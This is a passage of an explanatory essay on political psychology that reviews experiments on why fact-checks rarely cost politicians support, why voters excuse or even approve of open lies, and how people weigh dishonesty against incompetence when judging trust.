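Swire and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to vote for Trump before and after the corrections. In the second experiment, his Republican supporters became slightly less likely to vote for him, with an average drop of 0.21 points on the ten-point scale. In the first experiment, a similar decline occurred whether or not the statements had Trump's name on them, so learning that he had said something false probably did not cause it. Among Democrats, however, those who had lost the most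 belief in his false statements a week later had also cooled towards him the most. Losing belief in the statements may have made them like Trump less, but disliking him more could also have made them believe him less.

The equal mix of true and false statements may have protected Trump, because a true statement offset each falsehood. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore showed some participants many more false statements than true ones. According to Northeastern University's *Learning that Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump lied doesn’t change supporters’ opinions*, half of the study's 1,500 American participants saw statements by Trump and half saw statements by Senator Bernie Sanders. Participants' feelings towards both men worsened when falsehoods clearly outnumbered true statements, but the researchers called the effect "extremely small". Democrats and Republicans responded alike.

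Coppock and colleagues also found that attitudes moved by less than half a point out of 100, but they mainly measured attitudes towards the person a false claim was about. For example, one claim accused the judge Amy Coney Barrett of making homophobic remarks, and participants rated Barrett. This shows that correcting a smear does little for its victim's popularity, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people punish whoever spread it.

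A French experiment found that a politician can gain support from false claims even when a correction follows immediately. In March 2017, a month before the first round of the presidential election, Guriev, Zhuravskaya and colleagues recruited 2,480 people from five regions where the far right was strong (*Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, 2017). They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read misleading statements about immigration by the far-right candidate, Marine Le Pen. A second read official figures on the same subjects, a third read her statements followed by the figures, and a fourth read nothing.

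In one statement, Le Pen said that 99 percent of the migrants in pictures she had seen were men. She argued that men fleeing persecution would not leave their families behind, so these men must have come for money. The United Nations refugee agency estimated that 58 percent of those crossing the Mediterranean in 2015 were men, 17 percent women and 25 percent children.

Reading Le Pen's statements raised the share of people intending to vote for her by about 5 percentage points, whether or not the official figures followed. Yet participants learned the official figures and trusted them more than Le Pen's. Her statements alone made people 13 points more likely to think that refugees come for economic reasons, but the increase was 7 points when the official figures followed.

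Guriev and colleagues think the main reason is that any text about immigration, true or false, makes immigration seem more important, which helps a candidate who campaigns against it. The results for the official figures alone fit this explanation. On average, the figures did not reduce support for Le Pen. They raised it by 5 points among people who had overestimated unemployment among immigrants, although they should have reassured those people. Le Pen may also have sounded more moderate in the quotations than some voters expected.

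The statements in this study were misleading rather than plain lies. A listener could take "99 percent" as a way of saying "mostly", so outright lies might have lost Le Pen more support. The researchers also measured voting intentions, which usually change more easily than votes.

### Why accepting a correction need not change support

One reason is that supporters could correct their beliefs about crime without concluding that Trump had lied. As Nyhan and colleagues point out, his convention speech described an "epidemic" of violent crime without directly saying that crime had risen. A supporter could accept the official figures and still think that Trump had exaggerated or had been talking about particular cities. The main questions in both experiments were about crime and jobs, not Trump's honesty.

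Supporters may also protect a politician by thinking less of sources that contradict him. In the Morning Consult sample, Trump supporters who read the fact-check rated the accuracy of federal crime statistics at 2.7 out of 4, compared with 3.0 among those who read only his claims, even though the same statistics had just changed their minds about crime. Kunda's theory can explain this. The figures gave a clear answer about crime, but whether government statistics are trustworthy in general is a vaguer question, so people's wishes can influence their answer more.

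Nyhan and colleagues also looked for another kind of excuse. Trump supporters who accepted that crime had fallen might credit tougher policing and longer sentences, an explanation that suits conservatives. The researchers found no sign that people chose explanations to suit their politics. The evidence for excuses is therefore mixed, and a theory that lets people's wishes influence any of several judgements is hard to refute.

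Supporters also care about things other than honesty, as Greg's reasons for backing Trump showed, so a fact-check may lower their support by too little to measure. Suppose honesty makes up a tenth of a supporter's opinion of a candidate, and a fact-check lowers her rating of his honesty by 10 points out of 100. Her overall opinion then falls by one point. If supporters' opinions typically vary by about 25 points, a simple comparison of two groups would need nearly 10,000 people in each to have a good chance of detecting that drop. A study with a few hundred supporters would usually miss it, even if every one of them had thought honestly about the fact-check and marked the candidate down for it.

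Supporters may have already expected falsehoods. Briony Swire-Thompson, who led the study of Sanders and Trump, suggested to Northeastern University that people have so little faith in politicians that there is little left to lose. Someone who already assumes that half of a politician's statements are false learns nothing new from a list in which half are false. A mostly false list should lower their opinion of the politician a little, which is roughly what the study found.

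These reasons can apply together, but only discounting unwelcome evidence requires motivated reasoning. A supporter can accept that a claim was false and still stay loyal because she thinks it served a good cause.

### Wishes or prior beliefs

Some researchers doubt that experiments have shown motivated reasoning at all. American Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to believe that humans are the main cause of climate change, and a common explanation is that Republicans reject evidence they dislike. James Druckman and Mary McGrath review the evidence in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* and argue that it fits another explanation equally well, in which everyone is trying to be accurate but people differ about which evidence is credible.

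An example shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Dana and Eli support the same candidate. Dana's evidence about his honesty is evenly balanced, so she should put the odds that he is honest at 1:1. But she wants him to be honest, and that wish triples whatever odds her evidence supports, so she puts them at 3:1. Eli has no such wish. He has followed the candidate for years and has concluded from what he has seen that the odds are 3:1.

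A fact-checker now catches the candidate in a falsehood. A dishonest candidate is five times as likely as an honest one to tell this kind of falsehood.

| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of honesty from the evidence beforehand | 1:1 | 3:1 |
| Stated belief beforehand | 75% | 75% |
| Odds from the evidence after the fact-check | 1:5 | 3:5 |
| Effect of the wish | Triples the odds | None |
| Stated belief after the fact-check | 37.5% | 37.5% |

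Dana and Eli will always give the same answers as each other, however much evidence they see, because the result is the same whether the tripling comes before or after the evidence. The political scientist Andrew Little argues more generally that a person whose wishes distort her beliefs in this way looks exactly like an unbiased person who started with a different opinion.

The wish could also make Dana trust the fact-checker less, and she would then look like someone with an honest reason to distrust fact-checkers. Two people who start with different opinions of the same sources can also come to disagree more while reasoning perfectly, as Ann and Bob did after reading the Herald and the Tribune.

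In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticize two common kinds of experiment on these grounds. In one, all participants read about the same research methods, but half learn that the study reached a conclusion they like and the other half learn that it reached one they dislike. People usually rate the study more highly when they like the conclusion. But an unwelcome conclusion often contradicts what the reader already believes, and even someone who only wants to be right should think less of a source that asserts something unlikely, as Anna did.

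In the other kind of experiment, researchers attribute the same statement to different parties or politicians. Swire and colleagues used a version of this design, comparing statements with and without Trump's name. His supporters believed both the true and the false statements more when they saw his name. They may have wanted Trump to be right or thought, mistakenly or not, that he usually is.

A better experiment would change what people wish to believe without changing the information they have. Paying people for correct answers comes close, because it gives them a reason to be accurate but no new information about the subject. Nyhan and colleagues cite such an experiment by Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood, in which paid participants gave more correct answers but thought the study less fair when they did so. This suggests that wishes affect at least what people say. However, some participants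 may have known the right answer all along and given the wrong one to show loyalty to their party. In that case, payment would change their answers without changing their beliefs.

Motivated reasoning does not easily explain one result from the 2020 experiments. When Coppock and colleagues corrected false claims that suited Democrats, Democrats changed their beliefs more than Republicans did. If people resist bad news about their own side, Democrats should have changed theirs less. The researchers suggest that Democrats changed more because they found PolitiFact more credible than Republicans did.

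A British experiment also suggests that people reject corrections because they don't find the source credible. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) tested fact-checks of claims from the Brexit campaign, including one that blamed immigration from the European Union for pressure on the National Health Service. Leave supporters were unlikely to change their beliefs when the correction came from The Guardian, a left-leaning newspaper, but did change them when it came from an independent fact-checker or The Daily Telegraph, a conservative newspaper. If they had simply been unwilling to give up a useful claim, the Telegraph's correction should have failed too. However, they may distrust The Guardian partly because they want to, so the result does not rule out motivated reasoning.

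The two explanations suggest different remedies. If supporters distrust the messenger, a messenger they trust should help, as the Telegraph did. If they are protecting their side, making a correction less threatening to their loyalties would help more.

### Preferring advisers who share one's politics

Shared politics can affect whom people consult on questions unrelated to politics. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to decide whether coloured shapes were "blaps", a category the researchers had invented. Participants thought they could learn the rule by trial and error, but there was no rule, so they could only guess. They also answered political questions between shapes.

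After each answer, participants saw the answer of one of four computer programs presented as other people, and on the shape questions they also learned whether that answer was right. Two of the programs agreed with the participant on 80 percent of the political questions and two on 20 percent. Within each pair, one was right on 80 percent of the shape questions and the other on half. Participants then judged 120 new shapes and could choose which of two sources to consult for each. They expected a bonus for good performance, so they had a reason to choose the more accurate source.

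| Source | Chosen, experiment 1 | Chosen, experiment 2 | Rated competence, experiment 1 | Rated competence, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, 80% accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Similar politics, 50% accurate | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Different politics, 80% accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Different politics, 50% accurate | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

Participants with no preference would have chosen each source 25 percent of the time. The actual participants favoured both accurate sources and sources who shared their politics. In the first experiment, they chose the accurate source with different politics less often than the like-minded source who was guessing. In the second experiment, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. In both experiments, they rated the like-minded guesser as more competent than the accurate source with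 different politics.

In the first experiment, participants were also more willing to change an answer when a like-minded source disagreed with it. The higher competence ratings statistically accounted for this extra influence, so people seem to have followed like-minded sources because they thought those sources were better at the task.

Prior beliefs alone cannot easily explain this. Participants saw each source judge 20 shapes, and the accurate sources got 16 right while the guessers got 10. Suppose someone knows that one of two sources is right 80 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, but does not know which is which. A source that is right 80 percent of the time is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so each of the accurate source's six extra correct answers multiplies the odds in its favour by four. Together they favour that source by 4⁶, or 4,096, to 1. No reasonable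 expectation that political allies are better at classifying shapes would be strong enough to outweigh this evidence.

Real participants could not remember every answer, so they may have relied on a vague good impression instead. Marks and colleagues predicted the result from the halo effect, in which people who think well of someone in one respect tend to think well of them in other respects. This differs from motivated reasoning, because a political side gains nothing from an ally being good at blaps.

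The findings are limited because the researchers continued only with participants who could correctly say which sources were more similar to them, 97 of 154 in the first experiment and 101 of 186 in the second. People who had paid less attention to the sources' politics might have been less influenced by them. The sources were inaccurate rather than dishonest, so the experiments show how shared politics can hide a poor track record, but not how people would treat a political ally they had caught lying.

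### When falsehoods may cost politicians more

Trump, Sanders and Le Pen were all famous, and most participants had firm opinions of them before the experiments began. Trump was also well known for exaggerating, and Nyhan and colleagues note that this may have given his supporters practice in justifying their support. The researchers expect fact-checks to matter more for less familiar candidates and in elections where party loyalty is weaker.

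Amanda Wintersieck's 2017 study of a statewide race gives this some support. Her student participants thought better of a candidate's debate performance after a fact-check found the candidate's statements accurate. But voters might not punish dishonesty as much as these students rewarded honesty.

Politicians seem to think fact-checks can hurt them. Before the 2012 elections, Nyhan and Reifler sent letters to randomly selected American state legislators, warning them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely than others to receive a poor fact-checking rating or to have their accuracy publicly questioned. Fact-checks may therefore discourage some falsehoods even if a popular politician loses few votes because of them.

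### Disputing the record

A politician can also try to stop people from believing a correction. When a journalist pointed out that FBI figures contradicted Trump's account of crime, Manafort questioned the figures and suggested that the FBI could not be trusted, because it had not recommended charges against Hillary Clinton over her emails.

Nyhan and colleagues tested both replies. In the Morning Consult sample, the fact-check lowered Trump supporters' rating of the rise in crime by 0.86 points on its own, by 0.55 when Manafort's denial followed, and by 0.52 when he also attacked the FBI. The pattern on Mechanical Turk was similar. Each figure has a sizeable margin of error, but the replies appear to have undone roughly a third of the fact-check's effect. Supporters who read the fact-check and a reply still ended up with more accurate beliefs than those who read only Trump's claims.

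Politicians can use the same tactic against a true story or a real recording by calling it fake. The claim is plausible because audiences know that some stories and recordings are fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit to a guilty politician the "liar's dividend".

A politician who denies a scandal may create uncertainty by saying that nobody can tell what is true any more, or may rally supporters by blaming the story on political opponents. In survey experiments with American adults, both kinds of denial increased support for politicians facing a written report of a scandal. Support also rose outside the politician's own party, which suggests that partisan wishes are not the only cause. Even a neutral voter may reasonably become less sure of a story after hearing a denial.

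In the earlier example, a listener's confidence that a source was reliable fell from 50% to 17% after a proven falsehood. Suppose the source then persuades her that there is a 50% chance that someone made up the incident. If someone did, she has learned nothing about the source from it, and her confidence should still be 50%. Averaging the two possibilities gives about 33%, so the denial has restored half the confidence she lost.

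The same claims did little against video of the scandal, which left viewers less room for doubt.

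## Lies taken as sincerity or loyalty

Supporters who deny that a politician lied, or excuse the lie as an exaggeration, still treat lying as a fault. But James Cassidy, the Ohio voter who knew that Trump's wiretapping claim was false, was pleased that Trump had made it. Some researchers think voters like him take an obvious lie as a sign that the politician is on their side. Others think many voters judge honesty by whether a speaker sincerely says what he feels, and care less about accuracy.

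### Lies that everyone can recognise

*The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue* (Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of lie. The first, the special-access lie, is about something the speaker knows and the audience cannot easily check. Bill Clinton's denial of a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky was one. Politicians who tell such lies hope nobody will find out.

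A common-knowledge lie is about something anyone can check. In the pure case, the speaker and the audience both know that the statement is false, and the speaker knows that the audience knows. One example is Trump's claim that his electoral college victory was the biggest since Ronald Reagan's, although George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton and Barack Obama had all won by more. Many lies fit this description only partly, such as Hillary Clinton's statement that she had never sent or received an email marked classified.

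Bill Clinton's denial could help him only if people cared whether it was true, so by making it he implicitly upheld the norm of truth-telling. A politician who says what everyone knows to be false openly breaks that norm, and a crowd that applauds him joins him in breaking it. Hahl and colleagues count such statements as lies even though nobody is meant to believe them, because they define a lie as any assertion the speaker knows to be false.

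### Why an open lie can look like commitment

The theory is about politicians who combine such lies with demagoguery, meaning appeals to prejudices that many people hold privately but that established leaders condemn. A voter who resents those leaders wants to know whether a candidate who promises to fight them means it. Anyone can make that promise, and the candidate could make peace with the establishment after winning. But if he breaks its rules so flagrantly that it will never accept him, he gives up that option. The establishment's outrage then makes him more credible to people who dislike it. A polite opposition candidate may seem more likeable and competent, but voters have less reason to be sure of his commitment.

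This applies the earlier reasoning about sources to loyalty instead of accuracy. Suppose a voter thinks a candidate is equally likely to be a committed opponent of the establishment or a careerist who hopes to join it. Committed opponents flout its norms 40% of the time, while careerists, who have more to lose, do so only 5% of the time. If the candidate flouts them, the voter's confidence that he is committed should rise from 50% to 89%. If flouting the norms carried no risk, careerists would do it just as often as committed opponents, and the voter would learn nothing from it. The signal should also weaken once flouting the norms starts to win elections, because careerists then have a reason to do it too.

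Only some voters want such a candidate. Hahl and colleagues expect to find them where there is a "crisis of legitimacy", the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset's term for when a group believes that the political system treats it unfairly. In a representation crisis, outsiders think that leaders who claim to govern for everyone really serve themselves or a privileged group. The Louisiana politician Huey Long appealed to this grievance when he challenged Franklin Roosevelt with his "share our wealth" movement. In a power-devaluation crisis, a formerly dominant group thinks that leaders now unfairly favour newcomers. The Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s, for example, accused the government of bringing in masses of unskilled immigrants to suit corporations.

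The theory also predicts that voters who consider the system fair will think less of a lying demagogue, even one from their own group. Simple partisanship would lead them to defend him whether or not they considered the system fair.

### A fictional college election

Hahl and colleagues tested these predictions in early 2017 in two online experiments, with 424 and 400 participants. To create partisans without using real politics, they asked participants to rank paintings by Klee and Kandinsky, then told them their choices revealed a personality type, "Q2" or "S2". The researchers actually assigned the types at random. Participants then read about a student election between a Q2 candidate and an S2 candidate, in which the main issue was whether to ban alcohol on campus.

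In the first experiment, the S2 candidate was an outsider who opposed an existing ban, and the Q2 candidate was the incumbent. To suggest a representation crisis, the researchers told some participants that the incumbent had ignored a student's request for help with financial aid. They told other participants that he had gone out of his way to help. In the second experiment, the candidate who opposed a ban belonged to the established group, and the crisis was that the college administration had begun to side with newcomers who wanted a ban.

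During a debate, the anti-ban candidate dismissed research linking alcohol on campus to sexual assault, saying that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. In one version of the story, this was true. In the other, participants already knew that such a journal had published the research, and the candidate added that its authors had "a radical feminist agenda". Participants then rated his authenticity from 1 to 7, and the table shows the average ratings from people of his own type.

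| | Truthful candidate | Lying demagogue |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, crisis | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| Experiment 1, no crisis | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| Experiment 2, crisis | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| Experiment 2, no crisis | 4.72 | 3.68 |

As the theory predicted, one type of participant found the lying demagogue more authentic than the truthful candidate when the system looked unfair, and less authentic when it looked fair. The other type never found him more authentic. Trump voters and Clinton voters showed much the same pattern, although each of these subgroups had fewer than 30 people.

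The advantage of lying was 1.93 points in the first experiment and 0.51 in the second. They differ partly because the crisis made the truthful candidate look less authentic only in the first experiment.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the lie, because the lying candidate also made a misogynistic remark. The first experiment also tested the lie and the remark separately. Each made the candidate seem more authentic during the crisis, but by less than the two together. The second experiment did not test them separately. Some participants may also have thought the candidate was misinformed about the research rather than telling a common-knowledge lie.

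The researchers asked participants how enthusiastically students who opposed the ban would support the candidate, rather than having participants vote. The answers broadly followed the authenticity ratings. Hahl and colleagues call a politician like the lying demagogue an "authentic jerk". In the first experiment's crisis condition, participants of his own type rated him as slightly less considerate than the truthful candidate, at 3.07 compared with 3.36.

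### Trump voters after the 2016 election

Eight days after the 2016 presidential election, the same researchers surveyed 402 Americans online, including 186 Trump voters and 177 Clinton voters. Participants saw a 2012 tweet in which Trump said that the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to make American manufacturing uncompetitive. About 69% of Trump voters rated the statement as highly false and 5% as highly true. Yet 62% of them considered Trump highly authentic, while 30% of Clinton voters said the same of Clinton. Trump voters who saw the tweet as a challenge to the elite tended to find him more authentic, with a correlation of 0.36.

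This fits the theory, but the survey is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. The researchers told everyone that the tweet was definitely false before asking about it, so the answers do not show how many Trump voters already knew it was false. On average, Trump voters also agreed only slightly that he had been sending a message against the elite. They scored 3.67 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the midpoint and lower numbers meant more agreement.

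They also rated Trump as fairly sincere, at 2.87 on a scale where 1 was the most sincere. This was slightly worse than the 2.48 they gave him for authenticity, but it does not suggest that they saw him as a knowing liar. Many may have thought he was wrong about climate change but meant what he said.

### Judging allies by the message and opponents by the facts

Kim, Hahl and colleagues (2024), in *When Truth Trumps Facts*, studied more directly how voters justify falsehoods. In six online surveys, they showed Americans divisive statements by politicians, each with a note that independent fact-checkers had found it non-factual. Participants rated whether each statement was based on objective evidence and whether it was true. They also said whether it was more important for the statement to be based on evidence or "to send the right message about American priorities".

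One statement was Trump's claim that criminals and "unknown Middle Easterners" were travelling in a caravan of migrants towards the American border. Across the five surveys that included statements by Trump, his supporters rated the truth of the statements at 5.2 out of 7 on average and other participants rated it at 2.2, according to Rice Business' *Flexible Morals*. The two groups differed much less over whether the statements were based on evidence. *Flexible Morals* gives an average of 3.65 for Trump's supporters, 0.9 points above the others, while MIT Sloan's *US voters exhibit ‘flexible morals’ when confronting misinformation* gives 3.96, a gap of 1.15 points. Both sets of figures suggest that many supporters called a statement true without thinking there was much evidence for it.

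Democrats did the same for their own politicians. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had written that police brutality was a leading cause of death for young men "across the board". On the seven-point question about standards, Democrats were 1.4 points closer than Republicans to saying that the message mattered more than the evidence. Another survey used President Joe Biden's false statement that COVID vaccines stopped people from spreading the disease. One Biden voter argued that most people knew no vaccine could do this completely, and that Biden was right to use strong, emotional language to encourage a patriotic act.

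Kim and colleagues use the term moral flexibility for when people change the standard by which they judge a statement to suit the speaker. They distinguish it from factual flexibility, when people change their view of whether the evidence supports the statement. They found both, and moral flexibility was slightly stronger among Republicans. In Civil Beat's *Why voters often defend political misinformation* (2024), Minjae Kim compares the moral justification to the usual defence of the Santa Claus story, that it protects children's innocence and imagination.

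The samples were not nationally representative, and the researchers devised the measures themselves. They also chose statements that were false and divisive, so voters may be less forgiving of a politician who lies about a tax return. *Moral justification for misinformation* (2025), a related survey experiment conducted during the 2024 presidential campaign, examines how consistently voters apply moral and democratic standards to misinformation, and how those standards interact with the misinformation voters perceive in the campaign.

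### Being trusted by one's own side

Voters do not excuse every falsehood that helps their party. *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why* (Galak and Critcher, 2022) reports five studies of conservative and liberal Americans that compared statements the media had identified as untrue. Some were policy falsehoods, which support a party's agenda, such as the Republican Ben Carson's claim that unemployment goes up every time the minimum wage does. Others were personal falsehoods, such as Carson's stories about knife fights in his youth, which people who knew him then did not remember.

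Both Republicans and Democrats found their own party's falsehoods more acceptable than the other party's. Some doubted the media report or thought the politician had made an honest mistake, but these excuses did not fully account for the difference. Participants were most lenient about policy falsehoods. They showed less favouritism over personal falsehoods and over electoral falsehoods meant to stop eligible people from voting. If participants had cared only about their side's success, they should have excused electoral falsehoods too, since these can help a party win.

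Galak and Critcher explain this by separating two judgements about a politician: general trustworthiness, or whether people of any party can trust him, and partisan trustworthiness, or whether his own side can trust him and the other side cannot. A falsehood can damage general trustworthiness among both allies and opponents, but a falsehood about policy also suggests that the politician will put his party's goals first. Participants who saw a politician on their own side as trustworthy in this partisan sense were more likely to accept the falsehood and to regard him as a moral person even outside politics.

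In Mayer and colleagues' terms, partisan trustworthiness resembles benevolence that extends only to one's own group. It does not require a crisis of legitimacy or a lie that everyone recognises. A voter content with the political system might still value a politician who slightly distorts the facts about the minimum wage, because the distortion shows whose interests he serves.

### Sincerity as a standard of honesty

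Voters may also call a politician honest despite his false statements because they mean something different by honesty. In *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2023) distinguish belief-speaking, which is expressing what one thinks and feels whether or not it is accurate, from fact-speaking, which is looking for accurate information and changing one's beliefs to fit it. They suggest that this distinction could explain why around 75% of Republicans called Trump honest in polls during his first term, while fact-checkers recorded more than 30,000 false or misleading claims.

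This explanation is easy to confuse with the theory of common-knowledge lies. A belief-speaker means what he says, while a common-knowledge liar knows his claim is false and expects his audience to know too. Mark Hittle, the Ohio voter who thought Trump believed his own wiretapping claim, was defending Trump's sincerity, but Cassidy was not.

Lasser and colleagues analysed about four million tweets that members of Congress posted between 2011 and 2022 to see how politicians use the two styles. They listed 37 words typical of each style, and a computer program scored every tweet by how closely its language resembled each list. Both styles became more common in both parties, especially after the 2016 election. The researchers then checked the websites the politicians had linked to against NewsGuard, a database that scores news sites for trustworthiness from 0 to 100.

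Republican politicians linked to less trustworthy sites when their tweets contained more belief-speaking. Lasser and colleagues report a 12.8-point drop in site trustworthiness for a 10% increase in belief-speaking, but the coefficient in their statistical model seems to imply a drop of only about 1.3 points for a 0.1 rise in the belief-speaking score. Democrats showed no clear relationship in the main analysis. The results are correlations, and the researchers did not measure how honest voters thought these politicians were. A tweet can also express a sincere belief that is accurate.

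People tend to reply to politicians in the same style, answering belief-speaking tweets with belief-speaking and fact-speaking tweets with fact-speaking. *Different honesty conceptions align across US politicians' tweets and public replies* (Carrella, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern by applying the same scoring to 97,510 replies to tweets by 728 politicians. A group of 2,105 users who had replied to both kinds of tweet from the same politician also adjusted their style to the tweet, which suggests that the pattern isn't just a result of people following politicians who talk the way they do.

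An experiment with 394 participants confirmed that a tweet's style leads people to reply in the same style. Carrella and colleagues used an AI model to write a belief-speaking and a fact-speaking tweet on each of ten political issues, then randomly chose which version each participant would answer. On Twitter, fact-speaking tweets had also drawn slightly less hostile partisan language, but the experiment did not reproduce this. The matching shows that people readily switch between the two styles, but not that they believe or trust the politician, since they can also attack him in his own style.

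### What happens when people adopt a sincerity standard

In *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy*, Huttunen and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people's standard of honesty changes what they will accept from a politician. Their four experiments, three in Britain and one in the United States, had 1,537 participants in total. Each participant read about a fictional person who judged honesty by either sincerity or accuracy, then answered questions from that person's point of view.

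Participants next read about an invented politician, Mr Smith, who either followed democratic norms or broke them. He also either told the truth or lied, for example by using fabricated data to support changes to parliament. They then rated how acceptable they found dishonesty, incitement and a politician's attempts to expand his own power.

People who took the sincerity perspective were more tolerant of dishonesty and of expanding power in all four experiments, and of incitement in three. The effects were small to medium. In the fourth experiment, which recruited equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing participants, the accuracy perspective lowered average tolerance by 0.63 points on a seven-point scale among left-wing participants and by 0.35 among right-wing participants. Right-wing participants who took the accuracy perspective were slightly less tolerant than left-wing participants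 who took the sincerity perspective.

In all four experiments, participants rated Mr Smith as less honest and were less tolerant of incitement when he lied. They also rated him as less likeable in two experiments and were less tolerant of expanding power in the last. His lies made no reliable difference to how acceptable they found dishonesty. These results are consistent with Hahl and colleagues' findings, because the scenarios did not make participants members of a group that the system had treated unfairly. In the college election, a lying candidate also did badly when there was no crisis.

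Three of the nine predictions failed. The researchers had expected people who preferred accuracy to like accurate politicians more than sincere ones. They had also expected people who preferred sincerity to like sincere politicians more, and to keep liking a sincere politician who broke democratic norms. In two experiments, participants even thought Mr Smith was more honest when they took the accuracy perspective. The sincerity standard therefore made people more permissive without making them like the politician more or think him more honest.

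Participants who judged by sincerity may have been more tolerant because of Mr Smith's manner rather than the standard they applied. He always spoke in the style that matched the participant's assigned perspective, so these participants read about a politician who spoke his mind whatever the evidence. The main analysis excluded people who said they had not adopted their assigned perspective, but including them gave much the same results.

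### Reasons or afterthoughts

When voters say that a falsehood sends the right message, they may be giving their reason for accepting it or defending a politician they already support. Kim and colleagues' participants switched standards, which suggests that allegiance often comes first. They tended to demand evidence from politicians they opposed, whereas someone who sincerely believed that messages matter more than evidence could have rejected those politicians' statements for sending a bad message. The surveys also made this switch easy, because the fact-checkers' note gave a politician's opponents a ready objection and left supporters with the message as the obvious defence.

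Voters seem to adjust other moral judgements to fit their politics. *New study indicates Republicans revised their moral beliefs* (Dolan, 2022) describes research in which Americans of both parties brought their perceptions of leaders they supported into line with their own moral beliefs.

The college election is better evidence that a grievance can cause approval of a liar, because participants had no earlier loyalty to either candidate and the researchers decided at random who would read about an unfair system. Hahl and colleagues still describe the result as motivated reasoning, since aggrieved voters choose the interpretation that suits them, but argue that the facts limit which interpretations they can choose. Voters can plausibly see a man who insults the establishment as its enemy, but not easily as a considerate person, and participants did not rate him as considerate.

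Huttunen and Lewandowsky's results suggest that a standard can also influence people's judgement when someone else supplies it. However, participants had agreed to answer as another person would, so some of the effect may be role-playing. Researchers could test this more clearly by asking voters which standard they prefer before telling them who made a statement, then checking whether they stick to it.

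Survey answers may also express loyalty, as when a Trump supporter calls a statement "true" only to show whose side he is on. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reports that paying for correct answers narrowed partisan disagreement by widely varying amounts in earlier studies, but that belief in new misinformation was resistant to such payments. This suggests that some partisans sincerely believe what they say.

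Paying people for accurate answers cannot settle whether they sincerely see a deeper truth in a false statement, because there is no agreed correct answer to reward. A voter might doubt the detail about Middle Easterners but still call the caravan claim true because he sincerely believes the government has lost control of the border. *Moral leniency towards belief-consistent disinformation may help explain its spread* makes a similar point, that a factually incorrect story can still fit what someone believes to be true.

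### Whether approval of a lie is trust

Voters can approve of a politician's lie without trusting what he says, and the lie can make them more confident that he will act for people like them. Voters who want less immigration might reasonably rely on such a politician to oppose it while ignoring his figures on crime, because they trust him as a representative but not as a source of information.

People can keep these two kinds of trust apart to some extent. In both British experiments in *Would I lie to you?*, participants who saw mostly false statements from politicians said afterwards that the politicians made more inaccurate claims in general. Participants who saw an even mix of true and false statements did not change their view. In Galak and Critcher's studies, falsehoods damaged general trustworthiness, which also suggests that people who approve of a lie may still treat it as evidence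 about the speaker.

The separation can fail when supporters have to guess which statements a politician means literally. In 2021, Kim and colleagues surveyed people who had voted for Trump in 2016 about his claim that the 2020 election was "rigged" or "stolen". Davis reports in *Tepper School Study Reveals Voter Moral Justifications for Politicians' Misstatements* that these voters were more likely to say the claim rested on objective evidence than on subjective views. Carrella and colleagues describe belief in the claim as apparently genuine and say it persists under methods that usually separate real belief from casual agreement. Some people who treated the tweet about China as a gesture may therefore have taken the election claim as fact.

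Confidence in a politician's loyalty may also lead supporters to believe him when they cannot check what he says. A voter who laughs off an obvious exaggeration about crowd size might still accept the same politician's account of a private negotiation, reasoning that he would not deceive his own side. Hahl and colleagues did not test this. They could have had the anti-ban candidate make another factual claim, unrelated to alcohol, and measured whether the people who found him most authentic were also the most likely to believe it.

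## Perceived competence and confidence as substitutes for honesty

A source can keep an audience that doesn't share its politics or enjoy its lies if people think it is good at what it does. Ability and integrity are two of the three qualities that make a source trustworthy, and ability might make up for a lack of integrity. That is a lot to make up for, because experiments on broken trust suggest that people usually judge dishonesty more harshly than incompetence.

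### The same false tax return, as a mistake and as a fraud

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared how people react to the same act when they think it was a mistake and when they think it was deliberate. In the study, 200 students, mostly from graduate business programs, played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a videotaped interview in which a recruiter told the applicant that, according to her references, she had filed a tax return at her last job that understated a client's capital gains.

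In one version of the video, the references blamed the applicant's poor knowledge of the tax code. In the other, they said she had done it on purpose. She then either took responsibility, apologized and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. The table shows the average ratings out of 7.

| Accusation and response | Integrity | Competence | Likelihood of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
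| Mistake, apology | 5.32 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Mistake, denial | 4.27 | 4.46 | 4.22 |
| Deliberate, apology | 2.73 | 5.74 | 3.57 |
| Deliberate, denial | 4.39 | 5.62 | 4.45 |

When an applicant was accused of incompetence, an apology worked better than a denial, but when the accusation was dishonesty, a denial worked better. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues argue that people judge skill and honesty differently from a single act. People take one home run as evidence of skill even if the player later strikes out, because a poor player could not have hit it. They take one embezzlement as evidence of dishonesty however many honest days follow, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them. An applicant who apologizes admits guilt and promises to improve. People believe the promise if the problem was a lack of skill, but they seem to treat an admission of dishonesty as conclusive evidence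 of the applicant's character.

This reasoning is sound if honest people very rarely commit such acts. Suppose that basically honest accountants falsify 1% of their returns and dishonest ones 20%. One falsified return divides the odds that an accountant is honest by 20. Each honest return multiplies those odds by only about 1.24, so it takes about 14 honest returns to offset one falsified return. Suppose also that able accountants make mistakes on 20% of difficult returns and weak ones on 60%. A mistake divides the odds that an accountant is able by three, and two correct returns more than offset it.

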